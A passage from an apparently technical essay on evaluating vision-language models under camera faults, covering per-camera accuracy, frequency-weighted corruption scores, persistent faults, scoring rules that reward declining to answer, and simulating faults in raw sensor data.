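When one of several cameras fails, the tester should report accuracy on questions about that camera's view separately from accuracy on the other questions. Suppose a car has six cameras, the questions are spread evenly over them, and a model scores 80% with pictures and 40% without. If one camera fails, average accuracy drops by only 6.7 points, but accuracy on questions about that camera's view drops by 40 points. Priyadershi and Frtunikj apply each corruption to all cameras at once, which suits fog but can't represent a single broken camera.

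A second camera doesn't always help. Ceccarelli and Secci also tested two detectors that need a pair of pictures, and damaged only one picture of each pair. Flare lowered these detectors' scores by at most 13 points, but a severe brightness fault in one camera disabled much of their detection.

A frozen frame is harder to test than a black one because the image looks normal. If the camera keeps sending a view from ten seconds ago, a model may read the image correctly and still report a green light that has since turned red. A single image can't show this fault, so the test needs a sequence with timestamps and questions about the present.

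Even when a corruption has a counterpart in real cameras, adding it in software can break its link with the scene. In a real photograph, blur along the road can be good evidence that the car is moving fast. Xie and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tended to answer "driving fast" when they added motion blur. That answer matches the recorded one in the example they show, but software blur is not evidence of speed, because a tester can add it to a picture taken from a parked car.

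### Equal weights and rare faults

Equal weights are especially misleading for sensor faults, because some are thousands of times rarer than others. Drenkow and colleagues point out that conditions also differ widely in their consequences. The figures below are invented.

| Fault | Photographs affected per 100,000 | Drop in accuracy | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smear on the lens | 5,000 | 4 points | 200 |
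| Flare | 2,000 | 15 points | 300 |
| Strong sensor noise | 1,000 | 3 points | 30 |
| Black image | 20 | 45 points | 9 |

With equal weights, the average drop is 16.8 points. The black image accounts for two thirds of that drop but less than 2% of the extra wrong answers, so a developer who followed the equal-weight score would work on the wrong fault.

Saxena and colleagues argue that safety-critical use calls for tests of everyday corruptions, but frequency shouldn't be the only reason to include a corruption. In a car, one wrong answer during a rare camera failure may do more harm than hundreds of misread shop signs.

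### Faults that last

A corruption set tests each image separately, but many faults persist from one picture to the next. Suppose a blind user photographs a packet three times, and each picture has a 20% chance of hiding the expiry date. If the cause is an unsteady hand and the chances are independent, all three pictures hide the date only 0.8% of the time. If the cause is a scratch that covers the same part of every picture, and the user holds the packet the same way each time, all three can hide it 20% of the time. A test on single images would show the same drop in accuracy for both causes.

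Synthetic corruptions can fail to keep dirt in the same place between frames, as real dirt would stay, even when the input is a sequence. Mammen and colleagues draw new corruption settings for each image, so a spot of dirt apparently jumps to a new place in every frame. A model that combines frames could then recover what the spot hides, which it couldn't do with real dirt.

Ceccarelli and Secci tested lasting faults by damaging every frame that a simulated self-driving car received. The car had 4 collisions in 150 trips with clean images, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with faint bands. These differences could easily be due to chance. With entirely black images, the car still completed some trips because it drove ahead on a straight, empty road. Longer tests can be as misleading as single questions if the task is too easy.

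### When "I can't tell" is the right answer

If a fault has removed the evidence, a careful model should decline to answer, but ordinary multiple-choice scoring favours one that guesses.

In DriveBench, GPT-4o's accuracy under a camera crash fell by 13 points when the question mentioned the corruption, and some models replied that they couldn't determine the answer from the image. Such responses may be sensible caution, but they don't prove that the models had noticed the damage. GPT-4o also lost 8.7 points when the question mentioned brightness, so the wording itself may have made it hesitate. When asked directly to name a sensor fault or count the failed cameras, the best model was right only 52% of the time.

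A fairer rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I can't tell" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With $\lambda = 4$, the threshold rises to 80%, which might suit medical questions. On 100 questions that a fault has made unanswerable, blind guessing among four options scores an average of 25 points under the usual rule and −50 with $\lambda = 1$, while always declining scores 0 under both. The set must also include questions that people can still answer, or a model that always declines would look ideal.

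A model can decline to answer at the right times only if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure of this is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. In the street-scene questions that Mammen and colleagues used, glare raised the accuracy of DriveFusionQA-4B from 35.3% to 36.4% but lowered its AUROC from 61.6% to 54.9%. Judged by accuracy alone, the glare would seem harmless, although it made the model's confidence a worse guide to when it should decline.

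The reason a model declines to answer also matters to the user. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) takes 572 pairs of questions and photographs from VizWiz and uses reasons recorded by crowdworkers to separate poor images, unclear questions and images that don't settle the question. A blind user can wipe a dirty lens, but that won't help if the label is outside the frame.

### Better tests and what they cost

The easiest improvement is to simulate the fault in raw sensor data and then run the image processor. To simulate a tenth of the light, the tester divides a pixel's 1,000 electrons by ten. This reduces the variance of the shot noise from 1,000 to 10, but a real pixel with 100 electrons has a variance of 100, so the software has to add noise with a variance of 90, plus fresh read noise. Demosaicing and noise reduction then turn this noise into realistic patches.

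This requires raw files, which ordinary VQA datasets don't include, and a copy of the camera's processing, which manufacturers often keep secret. Testers can estimate the raw data from a finished JPEG, but they can't recover clipped highlights or detail lost to compression. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) warns that camera simulation has generalised poorly to real conditions, so testers should include a few real photographs alongside the simulated ones. They can set the corruption levels in physical units, such as the amount of light.

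Recording real faults avoids these assumptions. A tester could show the 869 MMBench images from VLM-RobustBench on a screen and photograph them with the 27 manual settings of ImageNet-ES, with the lamps on and off. The questions and answers could be reused, so most of the time would go to taking the photographs. The 46,926 photographs would take about 19 hours plus exposure time, using the pauses that Baek and colleagues left between settings. The tester could also put a dirty or scratched glass plate in front of the lens.

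The clean comparison has to be a well-exposed photograph of the same screen, because the screen adds patterns and loses detail. Testing flare, moving objects and rolling shutter requires real scenes and new questions. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines synthesised damage with real recordings for questions about robots' surroundings. Every new camera model may need its own recordings.

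Neither method shows which faults deserve the most attention. Engineers usually decide this with a failure mode and effects analysis, which rates each fault by how likely it is, how much harm it does and how easily someone can prevent or detect it. A program can catch a completely black picture before it reaches the model, so that fault may deserve less weight than a smear, which is harder to detect. Ceccarelli and Secci used this analysis for their list but gave no risk ratings, because they found no reference data to base them on.

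A company can collect such data from its own users, though rare faults take a long time to count. If nobody finds a black frame in 3,000 photographs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Until better counts exist, the tester should publish the assumed frequencies and check whether the conclusion holds for other plausible values. In the invented example, doubling the number of smeared photographs would raise their extra wrong answers to 400 and make smears a bigger problem than flare.
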